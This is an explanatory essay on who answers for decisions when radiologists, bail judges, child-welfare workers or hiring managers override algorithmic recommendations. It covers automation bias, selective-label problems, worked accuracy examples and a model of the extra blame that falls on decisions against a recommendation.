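# Accountability and responsibility when a person disagrees with an algorithmic recommendation

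## What it means to disagree with an algorithmic recommendation, and who has to answer for it

Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare offices use software to score or sort cases. A person then sees the result and usually makes the final decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population lives in places where such tools inform judges' decisions about release before trial. At some point, the person deciding will disagree with the software's result. If the case then goes badly, somebody has to answer for it, whether the person who decided, the organisation that installed the software or the company that built it.

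Suppose software flags a bleed inside the skull on a CT scan of a patient's head. The radiologist looks at the marked spot, judges it to be a harmless fleck of calcium, and reports the scan as normal. Such cases are ordinary. For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had such a bleed detector in a network that reads scans remotely. Only two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and 21 said they felt legally vulnerable if they went against it. One wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me".

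### The people involved, and two kinds of disagreement

The flag on the scan is a *recommendation*, which is an output of an algorithm (a score, flag, classification or proposed action) that someone has to consider before deciding. The radiologist is the *operator*, who receives the recommendation and makes or signs the decision. The hospital is the *deployer*, because it put the software into use and sets the radiologist's hours and caseload. The company that built or supplied the software is the *developer*.

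*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses "recommendation" more narrowly, to mean an action that somebody has attached to a prediction. Kentucky's pretrial risk score ran from 0 to 24 points, and from June 2011 a state law recommended release without money bail for defendants scoring 13 or less. The legislature could have drawn the line at 4 points without changing the predictions. A judge can therefore accept the prediction but reject the action, because the judge weighs liberty against risk differently from the legislature. The radiologist's disagreement is more basic because it is about a fact, whether there is blood at that spot.

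When the radiologist reports the scan as normal, that is an *override*, a decision that goes against the recommendation in a particular case. The *Right to Override Act*, a bill on clinical software that Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, defines the term in nearly the same way. A person can override a recommendation without making an *objection to the system*, which is a complaint that the software is faulty in general. One radiologist in the survey wrote "Please remove AI completely", which is an objection to the system even if that radiologist had agreed with every flag that morning.

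An override and an objection need different evidence. Seeing one fleck of calcium can justify an override, while an objection needs a pattern across many scans, which a single radiologist may not be in a position to see. The override goes into the patient's report, and the objection goes to the hospital or the developer. The Senate bill has separate provisions for them, a right to override in time for the current patient and a channel for feedback about outputs that staff frequently have to override. Overrides can together become grounds for an objection if someone keeps and reviews *override data*, the records of how often, and in which cases, people followed or departed from recommendations.

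### Answering for the decision

Suppose the patient comes back two days later with a bleed exactly where the flag was. Someone will now want an explanation from the radiologist. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the source of the most often used definition, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their actions to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

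The radiologist is the actor, and the forum might be the hospital's review committee, a disciplinary tribunal or a court. The account is the radiologist's reason for reading the spot as calcium, the judgement is whether a competent reader could have done the same, and the consequences range from an awkward meeting to the loss of a licence. Bovens counts informal consequences such as bad publicity, and he holds that the possibility of consequences is what separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. Some institutions keep the software's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, but nobody has answered for a disagreement with those findings until a forum asks about it.

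Bovens describes two difficulties in European public institutions that also apply here. In the problem of many eyes, several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria, so a court and a professional body can reach different verdicts on one scan. In the problem of many hands, an outsider cannot easily tell who contributed what. The developer chose how sensitive to make the detector, the hospital bought it and set the reading pace, and the radiologist signed the report. A forum can respond by treating the organisation as a single actor, calling its head to answer for everyone, holding any member answerable for the whole, or judging each individual's own contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate, and gives the example of a disciplinary tribunal assessing how far a physician's own performance met professional standards.

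That seems right but incomplete. Such a tribunal has authority over physicians but not over software companies, so it can closely examine only the radiologist's role. The software can't account for the flag either, because Bovens's actors are people and organisations, and a bleed detector can't owe an explanation or face consequences for a bad one. If anyone is to account for the flag, it has to be the hospital or the developer.

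Being called to account also doesn't establish that the radiologist did anything wrong. "Responsibility" can mean several things here. *Causal responsibility* is contribution to the result. The normal report helped delay the patient's treatment, and a month of false alarms may have contributed too, by leading the radiologist to expect calcium. For the *responsibility of a role*, *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) adopts a distinction from the management literature between an obligation to perform a task properly, which one person can usually delegate to another, and accountability for seeing that it gets done, which mostly stays with the person who delegated it. In the network that Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed, the final interpretation remained the reading radiologist's job, with or without the software. Adensamer and colleagues add that people in this position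 mostly have no say in whether their organisation adopts the system.

*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of blame or praise, and it turns largely on what the person knew and could control. Imagine two radiologists who miss the same bleed. One enlarges the spot, compares it with an older scan and writes down why it looks like calcium. The other is forty scans behind and clicks the flag away. Their causal contribution is the same and so is their role, yet most people would blame only the second, and might hesitate even there if the hospital had set an impossible pace. (Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" describes a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.)

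*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it does not always coincide with blame. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if it did nothing wrong itself. The radiologist who dismissed the flag owes no compensation if the patient turns out to be fine, though dismissing it may still have been blameworthy. The profession is divided over who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* reports a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for a bad outcome and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises US experiments suggesting that lay jurors are more willing to hold a physician liable for rejecting AI advice.

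### Four outcomes, and which of them anyone sees

An operator can follow a recommendation or override it, and either choice can turn out right or wrong. "Right" and "wrong" here describe only whether the decision matched the facts, not how carefully the operator made it.

| Outcome | Head scan: the software flags a bleed | Bail: the software recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, and right | The report names a real bleed; treatment usually confirms it | The judge detains someone who would have reoffended; nobody can confirm it |
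| Followed, and wrong | The report names a bleed that isn't there; a repeat scan may reveal the mistake | The judge detains someone who would not have reoffended; nobody ever finds out |
| Overrode, and right | The patient goes home and stays well; usually nobody looks back | The defendant goes free and no new offence follows; visible, but easy to overlook |
| Overrode, and wrong | The patient returns with a bleed, and the flag is on file | The defendant goes free and reoffends; everyone sees it |

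The bail column shows the difficulty most clearly. A released defendant who reoffends turns up in the arrest records. Detained defendants have no chance to reoffend, so the records don't show which of them would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. Human decisions determine which outcomes are observed, and the observed cases are not a random sample of all cases.

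A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a sense of the scale. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report 948 first hearings in which the judge saw a recommendation, either to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge overrode it in 232 of them, about a quarter. In 162 of those overrides the judge gave a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail, and each of these could turn into a visible failure. In the other 70 the judge demanded cash against a recommendation of release. What those 70 people would have done on a signature bond is unknown, and the same goes for the 173 for whom judge and tool agreed on cash. (Some of them paid and went free, but under a condition that may have changed their behaviour.)

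Suppose a reviewer takes the 335 cases in which the tool recommended cash bail and counts the judge's known mistakes on the signature-bond question. All of them will come from the 162 overrides, because no mistake can show up in the 173 cases where the judge complied, however many of those people would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. The judge will seem to make mistakes only when overriding the tool, even if the overrides were much the better decisions. Albright builds the same asymmetry into a model of how judges choose, in which release followed by misconduct looks like a mistake, while detention rules out the event that would have tested the decision. Albright assumed this asymmetry and did not measure it, but it is hard to see how a court could avoid it.

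The skew reverses when the tool recommends release and the judge detains, because the override is then the decision nobody can check. The restrictive choice therefore escapes scrutiny, whether the tool or the judge favoured it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the two errors can also fall on different people. In lending, the lender loses money on defaults, while a creditworthy applicant who is turned away bears the error that never enters the data. That applicant can hardly bring a case to a forum, because no loan was made that could show they would have repaid it.

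Randomisation recovers part of the missing information. Call *q* the unknown share of all arrestees who would behave well if released. In each arm of the trial, let *m* be the share whom the judge released and who then misbehaved, and *r* the share whom the judge released and who behaved well. The judge's total error rate is *m* + (*q* − *r*), where *q* − *r* is the share who faced cash bail needlessly. Nobody knows *q*, but random assignment makes it the same, apart from chance, with and without recommendations, so subtracting one arm's error rate from the other's cancels it. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendations did not significantly change the error rate. Because this result compares error rates across the two arms, it does not show whether the judge was right about one particular person, which is usually what a forum wants to know.

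Disagreements are easier to settle in medicine, because a later scan can often show who was right, but a lot depends on who does the checking. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* describes a test of a bleed detector on 4,203 head scans in which 81% of the flags were correct. The gold standard was the radiologist's own impression, so the radiologist was right in every disagreement by definition. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared both the software and the routine radiology reports with a reference standard on 495 scans. The software missed 8 of 197 bleeds and raised a false alarm on 46 of 298 clear scans, while the reports missed 16 bleeds and announced 11 that weren't there. Those totals imply that when the software flagged a bleed and the report had none, the report was right between 69% and 85% of the time. A radiologist in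 that position would usually have been right, but wrong often enough to be a concern. These disagreements were found in retrospect and were not necessarily overrides, and patients just treated for a stroke are not typical.

Ordinary practice has no such second look at every patient. A case is reviewed only if the patient returns, and by then the bleed is easy to see. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and even jurors can see it. If the software flagged the bleed, there is also a record that it was pointed out before the patient returned.

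### Leaning too far either way

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it against other available evidence. A radiologist with this bias reports a fleck of calcium as a bleed because the system flagged it, even though the same fleck appears on an older scan, or misses a real bleed because the system didn't flag it. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish automation bias from complacency, which is a failure to monitor the system closely enough. In one laboratory study they describe, every participant showed some degree of complacency.

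*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it came from an algorithm, even when it is at least as reliable as one's own judgement. It often begins after someone sees the system make a mistake. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a good detector's flags because of one memorable false alarm.

When someone dismisses nine flags in ten, the override rate alone does not show whether that person is averse to software or the software is wrong nine times in ten. Telling the two apart requires data on outcomes. Of the 65 radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed, 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. The other radiologists' distrust of a conflicting flag may be justified, but the survey recorded opinions and did not check how often the radiologists were right.

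## When a person has good reason to disagree

A hospital manager who heard that only two of 65 radiologists trusted a conflicting flag might reply with a short argument.

1. On average, the system is more accurate than the radiologist.
2. When two judgements conflict, one should follow the more accurate judge.
3. So when the system and the radiologist disagree, the radiologist should follow the system.

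The argument for deference is stronger than it may sound to someone who has just dismissed a bad flag. Decades of research have found that statistical models predict better than human experts, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) acknowledge in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which otherwise defends human discretion. Anyone who wants to keep the freedom to disagree has to say where the argument fails and for which cases.

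### Whether the system really is more accurate

It can be hard to establish whether a person or an algorithm is more accurate. From August 2016, staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding whether to send an investigator. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have decided accurately for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for workers using the tool. The county then supplied a better dataset and different rules for excluding cases. When Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, the tool's accuracy was 48.4% and the workers' was 50.4%. They no longer think the data can show which of the two is more accurate.

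The measure of accuracy was also a problem. The tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another call, while the workers are deciding whether a family needs a visit now. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring the workers on the tool's target to judging "a player's performance at a game they are not actually playing".

A fair test would compare the person and the system on local cases, using an outcome that both are meant to judge correctly. Bleeding in the skull comes close to such an outcome because a later scan can usually show whether there was a bleed. Suppose the manager has run such a test and the system performed better.

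### Accuracy on the cases in dispute

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, each scan either shows a bleed or doesn't. The system gets 80 wrong, and the radiologist, reading without it, gets 150 wrong. These include 30 scans that both get wrong, so only the system is wrong on 50 scans and only the radiologist is wrong on 120. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree on exactly these 170 scans, and the radiologist is right on 50 of them, or 29%.

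Nobody could work out that 29% from the overall accuracy figures, which are 92% and 85%. It depends on how far the errors overlap. If the radiologist also erred on every one of the system's 80 scans, the radiologist would never be right in a dispute. If they shared no errors at all, the radiologist would be right in 80 disputes out of 230, or 35%. In general, if the system errs at rate *s*, the person at rate *p* and both together at rate *b*, the person is right in this share of disputes:

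(*s* − *b*) / (*s* + *p* − 2*b*)

Whenever *s* is smaller than *p*, the result is below one half. The manager is therefore partly right, because in yes-or-no cases the more accurate party is always right in most disagreements. A less accurate person who overrides the algorithm at every disagreement will do harm.

But the best response can differ among the 170 disputes. Suppose that in 40 of them the radiologist has an older scan that the system never received and, using it, is right in 30. In the other 130 disputes, the radiologist is right in only 20 (15%) and would do better to follow the system's recommendation.

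| What the radiologist does | Errors in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 80 |
| Always follows their own reading | 150 |
| Overrides only in the 40 disputes with an older scan, and is right in 30 | 80 − 30 + 10 = 60 |
| Overrides in 100 disputes that feel special, and is right in 40 | 80 − 40 + 60 = 100 |

So a person who is clearly less accurate than the system can still improve on it by overriding it in fewer than a quarter of their disagreements. The second step of the manager's argument wrongly treats average accuracy as accuracy in a particular case, when an operator often knows something about that case that the average leaves out.

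The last row of the table is a reason for caution, though. Most people feel they know something special about the case in front of them. A better test is whether the radiologist can name a relevant fact that the system didn't have, such as that the same fleck was there two years ago. "It just looks like calcium to me" isn't enough, because the system had the same image.

The table also gives every error equal weight. Suppose a missed bleed does nine times as much harm as a needless repeat scan. If the system flags a bleed and the radiologist sees calcium, dismissing the flag makes sense only when the radiologist is more than 90% likely to be right. If the system finds nothing and the radiologist suspects a bleed, acting on the suspicion makes sense whenever it is more than 10% likely to be right, so a 29% chance is enough. A person can therefore have good reason to override the system even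 when they expect to be wrong. A reviewer who only counts how many overrides turned out right would mark that person down for doing so.

### What happened when people overrode

The invented radiologist picked the right 40 disputes. Several studies suggest that many real operators don't.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. A manager made an "exception" when, for example, they hired a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool was not hired. Across 445 managers, Hoffman and colleagues found that a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Early departures matter to these employers because the median worker left after 99 days and the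 first weeks were paid training.

To check whether those managers had simply faced weak green applicants, the researchers looked at higher-scoring applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and who started work in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is noisy. The workers hired as exceptions didn't seem to be faster either, at least in the firms that recorded hourly output. The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like someone who had overruled the test. However, the result held up in applicant pools with enough greens to fill every vacancy.

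A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends will see more misconduct, even if the judge is no worse at telling who is risky. To account for this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers used the differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released.

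The data covered 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, their discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average share. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm and one in ten did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

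The more and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. Angelova and colleagues argue that the judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted when someone else on pretrial release had recently been arrested for a serious violent offence. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

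This finding does not support a general conclusion about judges, because the bail judges in that city usually decided from a written report before the hearing and had little chance to learn anything the report left out. Following the tool more often may not help much. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), describes judges who became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election, but misconduct changed little.

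Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that when merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool, they reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products still in their growth stage. A likely reason is that growing products have short sales histories, so the merchants knew things that the data didn't yet contain.

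In Allegheny County, faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool displayed the wrong score. This let researchers study how workers responded to a malfunctioning system. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed score, on a scale of 1 to 20, with the one the model should have produced for 11,802 calls between August 2016 and December 2017. Among cases displayed at 11 to 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and to about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, against 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers were acting on more than nervousness.

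The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. If the risk of foster care scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Workers sent investigators to 66% of all cases with that label, and to 57% of those that should not have had it. Most of the miscalculations were small, and the workers, unusually, could open the county's own records and find the family history intact. The study is good evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes when they have the raw information and know how to read it, but much weaker evidence about people who see only the score.

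The same workers also narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. On the corrected data, Stapleton and colleagues calculate that following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Some of the narrowing may come from investigating fewer families. Still, the overrides served the aim of reducing racial disparity, which a comparison of accuracy wouldn't measure.

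*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) has the strongest design on this side. It reports a randomised trial, also in child protection (N = 4,681), in which teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for some reported families, chosen at random, and not for others. They consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in families whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change.

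The teams got this result without following the scores. They investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm, but not more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score measured how much danger a child was in, while the workers also considered how much another investigation would help. For example, a family with an alarming history may have had four visits already and gain nothing from a fifth. A worker who closes such a case can fully accept the score and still have good reason not to act on it, much as a Kentucky judge could accept the risk prediction and reject the legislature's cut-off.

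The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. The claim that workers with the tool would have done better than the algorithm alone therefore rests on estimates of what the algorithm would have done. The 21% is the effect of having the score, including the cases in which teams followed it.

Extra information helps a person improve on a recommendation only if the information is good. The hiring managers had extra information from résumés and interviews, but their exceptions still went badly. A caller's account of what happened to a child last night is probably a better guide than a manager's impression of a candidate, which would help explain why the studies differ.

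### What changes as systems improve

All of these tools are simple by the standards of 2026. The bail tool added up points, and the score in the trial came from a form of logistic regression. A person may have much less to add to a modern system's recommendation.

*Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) compared physicians, large language models and combinations of the two on more than 2,000 written cases. The combinations did best, largely because people and models made different mistakes. However, the researchers combined the diagnoses statistically, so no physician had to look at a contrary answer and decide whether to give way, which seems to be the hard part. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than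 the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate than people.

The invented scans show why that might happen. Suppose a new version of the system makes only 20 errors, 15 of them shared with the radiologist, who still makes 150 and still overrides the system whenever an older scan seems to settle the matter. They now disagree on 140 scans, and the radiologist is right on 5 of them, under 4%. With the old system, the radiologist overrode it in 30 of the 50 disagreements where the radiologist was right and in 10 of the 120 where the radiologist was wrong. At the same rates, the radiologist would now override the new system in 3 of the 5 and in about 11 of the 135. These overrides used to cut errors from 80 to 60, but they would now raise them from 20 to about 28, even though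 the radiologist reads scans as well as before.

Whether the rates would stay the same depends on how the system improved. If the developer started giving it older scans, the radiologist no longer has an advantage. If it only got better at reading the current image, its remaining errors will tend to be ones that an older scan could expose, so the older scan becomes a better reason to override it. The operator therefore needs to know what goes into the system as well as how accurate it is. Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers in the trial understood what the score was based on.

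A person who disagrees with a much better system should usually give way, but that doesn't justify a rule against ever overriding it. Angelova and colleagues point out that no single rule on discretion suits a group whose members differ so much in skill. They suggest teaching others from the best judges' example and constraining the worst judges. That requires identifying the best judges, which can't be done from override rates alone.

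The 4% figure applies only when the system is working properly. If the database returns zeros one day, the person may be right in most disputes, but someone who has learned to give way 96% of the time is poorly prepared to notice. The hotline workers who caught the bad scores had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would have done as well, but they can't tell from their data.

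### Learning that the system is wrong

Two experiments with physicians suggest that seeing many outcomes may not teach an operator when a system deserves trust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

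The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

The physicians' choices made the mistake harder to notice. At those treatment rates, an average participant would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, and only about 14 of the 30 others. Anyone who looked only at recoveries would have thought the labels worked. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and few "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

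That can't be the whole explanation, because the second experiment removed the difference. In it, 118 physicians tested a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians overlooked both the bad classification and the useless drug. They gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when both ratings should have been zero.

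It is less clear how worrying this is for real hospitals. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. They knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories to consult, and the instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting a classification under those conditions could be sensible. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, since the physicians had seen 60 outcomes before giving them. The task was also easier than practice in one respect, since physicians in practice may learn the outcome weeks later or never.

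In the first experiment, the physicians' opinions of AI had no detectable effect on how they treated the two groups, so a warning to be sceptical might do little. Setting up the comparison deliberately would be a better way to find out whether a classification is any good. This is usually easier for an organisation with records of every case than for one physician who remembers recent ones.

### Whether the system counts as a peer

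Philosophers have long debated how a person should respond when an *epistemic peer* disagrees, meaning someone who has equally good evidence and is equally good at judging it. *Conciliationists* hold that the person should become less confident, and that two peers who contradict each other should often end up close to even odds. Defenders of the *steadfast* view reply that a person who has reasoned well may remain as confident as before. The question for medicine is whether this debate applies to diagnostic systems at all.

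In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) point out that a clinician can't argue with an opaque algorithm. Two radiologists who disagree about a spot can point to its edges, compare it with an older scan and discover that one of them overlooked something. If software gives no reasons, the radiologist can't tell whether it detected a faint sign of bleeding or misread an artefact in the image. Grote and Berens worry that clinicians in this position will defer to the algorithm to protect themselves.

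Despite this difficulty, the radiologist can't ignore the flag. A thermometer reading also comes without reasons, and it is still evidence. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure that a spot is calcium, but the system flags it as a bleed. The system is right 92% of the time, both when there is a bleed and when there isn't, and its errors are independent of the radiologist's. The radiologist's initial odds were 9 to 1 in favour of calcium. A flag is 92/8 times as likely if there is a bleed as if there isn't, so the odds fall to about 0.78 to 1, which is a 44% probability of calcium. This calculation uses an assumption about reliability but none about peers.

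Whether the system is a peer therefore matters less than whether the radiologist has a reason, independent of the disputed judgement, to discount its output in this case. Finding the same fleck on an older scan would be such a reason, as would learning that the detector often mistakes calcium for blood. Insisting that the spot is obviously calcium is not an independent reason, because that is the judgement in dispute. A steadfast philosopher might let someone who had read the image correctly rely on that reading, but the radiologist can't tell from their own point of view whether they have read it correctly.

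Another approach treats the system as a source of second opinions, which is how many people already seem to imagine it. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease with the clinical environment*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients about a tool for ruling out heart disease. Eight of the cardiologists and 12 of the patients said it could clarify or verify the physician's own analysis. But welcoming a tool as confirmation doesn't give people a plan for when it disagrees, and Drogt and colleagues list overruling the system among the ethical questions still open.

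Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, Second Opinions and Peer-Disagreement*, propose what they call a rule of disagreement. The physician can go ahead if the system agrees, and another human gives an opinion if it doesn't. This keeps people in charge of the contested cases and saves their time on the rest. In the first set of 1,000 invented scans, the rule would send 170 to a colleague, but nobody would recheck the 30 on which the radiologist and the system were both wrong. The colleague probably also shares some of the first radiologist's blind spots, and if the two of them routinely outvote a system that is right in 71% of disputes, the rule will protect the wrong answer. It works best if the colleague reads the scan without knowing which opinion is the radiologist's and which is the system's.

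*"I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That, Doctor"* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2023) considers conflicts in which neither the physician nor the system has made an identifiable mistake, and warns that the burden of proof can shift onto the physician. It looks for conditions under which a disagreement would be "meaningful", so that the physician can still take moral responsibility for the decision. Some shift seems fair. If the system is right in most disputes, a physician who overrides it should be able to give a reason. But proof that the system was wrong is more than anyone could have at the time, and more than a colleague would have to supply. A physician may also expect a heavier penalty for an error made against the system's recommendation than for the same error made in following it (the *deviation penalty*), which creates a motive to defer that has nothing to do with the patient.

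## Why an error against the recommendation costs more than the same error with it

Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then commits a new offence. If the court's risk tool had recommended release, the judge can point to the tool. If it had recommended detention, everyone can see that the judge went against it. A judge who expects more blame for going against the tool may follow its recommendation to avoid that blame.

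McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turned this idea into an economic model, which they revised in 2024.

### How a penalty changes the decision

In the model, the judge chooses between a safe option, detention, and a risky one, release. Detaining someone who would have behaved well has a cost of c_I, and releasing someone who then offends or misses court has a cost of c_II. Correct decisions have no cost.

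Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will misbehave if released. Release then has an expected loss of *p* × c_II, and detention has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × c_I. Release is the better choice as long as its expected loss is no larger than that of detention, which works out as

*p* ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Suppose the judge considers a bad release four times as serious as a needless detention, so c_I = 1 and c_II = 4. The threshold is then 1/5, and the judge should release anyone whose risk is 20% or less.

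We now add a tool and assume that errors against its recommendation bring an extra loss. If the tool recommends detention and the judge releases someone who misbehaves, the judge loses c_II + Δ_II. If the tool recommends release and the judge detains someone needlessly, the judge loses c_I + Δ_I. With these larger losses, the same comparison gives a different threshold for each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Threshold for release | With c_I = 1 and c_II = 4 |
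|---|---|---|
| Either one, without a penalty | c_I / (c_I + c_II) | 20% |
| Detention, with a penalty of Δ_II = 5 | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 1/10 = 10% |
| Release, with a penalty of Δ_I = 1 | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 2/6 = 33% |

If a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15%, release has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 and detention has one of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the judge should release. But if the tool has recommended detention, the judge's own expected loss from release rises to 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, while the expected loss from detention stays at 0.85, so the judge detains. The defendant is no more dangerous than before, because the 15% already includes whatever the judge learned from the recommendation. Compared with release, detention lowers the judge's own expected loss but raises the court's from 0.60 to 0.85.

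The penalty can also make a judge too lenient. For a defendant with a 25% risk, the expected loss is 1.00 from release and 0.75 from detention, so the judge should detain. After a recommendation of release, the judge's loss from a needless detention is 2, which raises the expected loss from detention to 1.50, so the judge releases the defendant.

In this version of the model, only errors carry the penalty, so it has little effect on a judge who is nearly certain. When the risk is 5%, the judge releases the defendant even if the tool recommends against it. The penalty changes the doubtful decisions. If it grew without limit, the judge would override the tool only when there was no chance of being wrong.

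McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. Suppose a judge estimates the risk at 15% for 50 defendants and 40% for another 50, and a tool recommends detention for half of each group at random. The judge would ignore the tool if there were no penalty, but with a penalty of Δ_II = 5, the judge detains the 25 people at 15% whom the tool flagged. Each of those decisions adds 0.25 to the expected loss, so the court would have done better without the tool.

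A good tool can do more good than harm even with a deviation penalty. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main example, the judge and the tool each hold half of the relevant information. With the costs above, the judge alone has an expected loss of 0.40 per defendant, which falls to 0.20 with recommendations and no penalty. A penalty of Δ_II = 5 raises the loss with recommendations only to about 0.21.

### Where the penalty comes from

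Audits can penalise mistaken overrides more than other mistakes, even when the reviewers are perfectly fair, if only overrides trigger a review. Suppose a hospital examines every missed bleed where the radiologist dismissed a flag, but only one in ten where the software also found nothing. A radiologist who misses a bleed after dismissing a flag is then ten times as likely to be reviewed as an equally careless colleague who missed one alongside the software. McLaughlin and Spiess add that a physician facing a malpractice claim has to show that they followed accepted practice, and that a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the test had favoured that person.

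A recommendation also leaves a record that critics can cite when a decision against it goes wrong. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail did not fit the earlier risk assessment. Without that assessment, they would have had to argue about whether anyone could have foreseen the danger. Albright also quotes a school therapist who imagined the same criticism over a patient flagged as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

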